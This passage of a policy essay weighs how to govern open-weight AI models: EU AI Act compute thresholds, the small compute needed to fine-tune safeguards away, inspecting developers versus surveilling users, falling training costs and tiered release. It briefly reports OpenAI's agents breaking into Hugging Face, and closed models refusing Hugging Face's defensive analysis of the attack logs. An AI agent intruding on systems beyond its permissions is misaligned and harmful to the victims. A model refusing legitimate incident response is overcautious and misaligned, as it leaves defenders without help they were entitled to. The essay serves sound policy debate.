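The EU AI Act is the clearest about open-weight models. It exempts many of their developers from some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers of open-source models with systemic risk have the same additional safety obligations as developers of closed ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code of practice that helps developers comply recognizes that they can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, according to Özcan and colleagues. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and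 documentation before release.

The Act does much less to restrain people who remove safeguards. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the original figure is unavailable and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

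Removing safeguards takes far less compute. Training requires roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the threshold, and training a model to stop refusing requests usually takes much less text. A person who published the altered model would probably not count as its provider under this test, although other laws might still apply.

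Enforcement is at an early stage. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed in response. In an open letter, several organizations and researchers urged European leaders to use the Commission's full powers, which include imposing fines and removing models from the market. The signatories also want officials to be able to verify developers' claims about their computing and test results. Removing a model from the market would have little effect on open weights that people had already downloaded.

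More rules may follow. On 18 November California proposed safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, partly to fill what it called a federal gap (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). At the end of the month, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were still calling for tighter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). Such rules would affect careless developers and those who object, if courts can reach them. They would not bind a foreign company that never offers its model where the rules apply.

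### From watching users to watching developers

The best argument for the seventh premise is that enforcing safeguards moves surveillance from a very large group to a very small one. Leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users. If only 100 developers could build dangerous models, and they used 1,000 large data centers, inspectors would have 1,100 organizations and buildings to watch, or about one for every 640,000 users.

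Inspecting developers also reveals less about people's private lives than surveillance of users does, because an inspector who counts chips or tests a model sees no conversations. Companies that build dangerous products generally expect inspections, as nuclear plant operators and drug manufacturers do. They can hire lawyers to challenge an inspector who goes too far, which few chatbot users could afford to do.

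Watching developers means watching their employees. Hendrycks and colleagues would let AI companies investigate job applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows, and have them share information about dismissed employees they consider serious security risks. These measures are intrusive and might affect tens of thousands of people, but those people have chosen to work with dangerous technology, and staff in nuclear plants accept similar checks.

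A bigger problem is that rules for developers can lead to surveillance of users. The export controls that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 were aimed at Anthropic, but to keep the model available, the company would have had to know its users' nationalities. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the government had treated access to a model on Anthropic's computers as an export. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would also force developers to check identities, but do little about domestic misuse.

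Liability could also push companies to monitor their users. A company that has to pay when users misuse its model has a reason to find out who they are, keep their conversations as evidence and report anyone who looks dangerous. A law that held companies liable only for missing or defective safeguards would create less of this pressure, because a company could defend itself with test results instead of users' records.

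Hendrycks and colleagues include monitoring and identity checks in their list of safeguards, alongside refusals and filters, and do not claim that their strategy replaces surveillance of users. They would remove some safeguards for verified scientists and business customers, keep them for new anonymous accounts, and withdraw access from people who attempt jailbreaks. Governments would monitor developers, who would continue to monitor some of their users.

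### When training becomes cheap

Watching developers is less intrusive than watching users only while there are few developers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Leading models have since become more capable, but the risk of misuse depends on the cost of reaching a fixed level of danger, which tends to fall as chips and training methods improve.

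In a hypothetical example, training a model that can help cause a catastrophe costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year.

| Years from now | Cost of the same capability | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Governments and the largest technology companies |
| 2 | $111 million | Thousands of large companies |
| 4 | $12 million | Many startups and universities |
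| 6 | $1.4 million | Small businesses and wealthy individuals |
| 8 | $152,000 | Small groups that pool their savings |
| 10 | $17,000 | Most people who can buy a car |

If the cost only halved each year, it would take about 16 years to reach the last row. The cost might also stop falling at some point, since nobody knows the minimum computing power a given capability requires. Slower progress would give inspectors more time when they can watch a small group, but the group would still grow.

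Regulators could limit inspections by watching only the largest training runs, but this fails when a smaller run can produce the same danger. If better training methods cut the necessary computing to a third each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²³ within a little over four years to cover the same capability. With each reduction, regulators would have to inspect more businesses and laboratories, most of them harmless.

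Howard argues that controls on training would eventually have to cover computers in people's homes. Graphics cards for computer games can also train AI models, and in 2023 gaming machines had more total computing power than the machines used for AI. Volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, as they have for scientific projects such as Folding@home. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher who studied how chips could help enforce rules on training, as writing that complete enforcement through hardware would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit considered ethically unacceptable.

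Home computers are not yet a good substitute for a data center. Machines that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it. Sending one terabyte, roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model, takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Researchers have found ways to exchange much less data, but training over the internet remains harder than training in one building. Hendrycks and colleagues note that large data centers hold most of the chips used for AI. For now, inspectors could ignore gaming computers without missing the most dangerous training runs.

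Howard is right about complete enforcement, but a partial system could still gain several years by watching the few organizations that can afford to train dangerous models. If physical chokepoints and other defenses are not ready by then, governments that want to prevent misuse would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which is the kind of surveillance that safeguards were supposed to replace.

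A single public release of a dangerous model's weights can end this period early, because inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a suitable computer instead of 100 developers. This is the main reason proposals for watching developers nearly always include limits on publishing weights.

### Who gains power

Howard objects mainly that such control gives too much power to a few people. A safe public service offers only a small part of what a model can do, while the company's staff can use all of it, including to build the next model. He expects this advantage to grow and anyone who wants power to try to steal the weights or get a senior position at one of the companies. He writes that a board that issued licenses could become the most powerful group in the world. He would regulate dangerous uses of AI and protect places such as chemical laboratories, rather than regulate the development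 of models.

The July 2026 letter makes a more practical version of this argument, which is that if a few closed models handle most AI tasks, each is a single point of failure that someone can breach or that can fail without outsiders noticing. Critics such as David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warn that safety rules for open models could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

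An incident that month shows how safeguards on every model could hurt users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the analysis because the evidence contained real attack commands, and the models' providers could not tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. According to Uren, Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If every capable model had refused, Hugging Face would have needed approval from one of the providers, perhaps OpenAI.

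Amodei replies that AI concentrates power anyway, because better models require more computing. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He believes the right rules could limit both the power of leading AI companies and the danger from their models, and he supports an oversight body similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. He has an interest in the answer because he heads one of those companies, as do many of the letter's signatories because they sell chips or earn money by hosting open models.

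Surveillance of users also concentrates power, since whoever holds people's conversations can search them for political opponents as easily as for terrorists. A regulator that can only test models and inspect data centers can still decide what AI will help people do, but it is less of a threat to an ordinary person because it doesn't learn what they ask.

However, the same companies can end up with both kinds of power. If a government enforced universal safeguards by ending open-weight releases, people would have to send all their difficult questions to a few companies. Those companies would control the most capable models, decide what everyone may ask and be able to keep records of the questions. Unless the rules also limited record-keeping, they could leave people under more surveillance than before.

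### Tiered release

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a model more openly if they can show that doing so is safe. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He would require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. Similarly, an article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

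The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, divides models into three zones:

- **Green.** The risk is acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable with precautions. The developer might release the model in stages, offer it only through a hosted service, or let approved users download it.
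- **Red.** The model crosses a line that the developer has set in advance, such as a level of biological danger, and the release stops.

Under the framework, a model's zone depends on what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, who might use it, where people will run it and how well society can withstand misuse. An open-weight model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't correct a mistake after release.

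The yellow zone is the hardest to manage. If 200 approved organizations download the weights and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Controlled downloads can delay public access, but a model too dangerous to release publicly is probably too dangerous to give to 200 organizations.

Developers also need a reason to accept the tiers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving leading American companies an exemption from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. This might draw users away from Chinese models with weaker safeguards, but the American models would have to be good enough to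 compete and safe even without their refusals. The institute thinks this is possible, though within narrow limits.

Tiered release involves monitoring developers and testing models without collecting data about users, so it comes closer to satisfying the seventh premise than chip tracking or identity checks do. The framework allows a riskier release where society is better prepared, for example because DNA suppliers screen their orders. Its weakness is that people in any country can download published weights, so a careful developer would have to choose the zone according to the least prepared country that an attacker could use.
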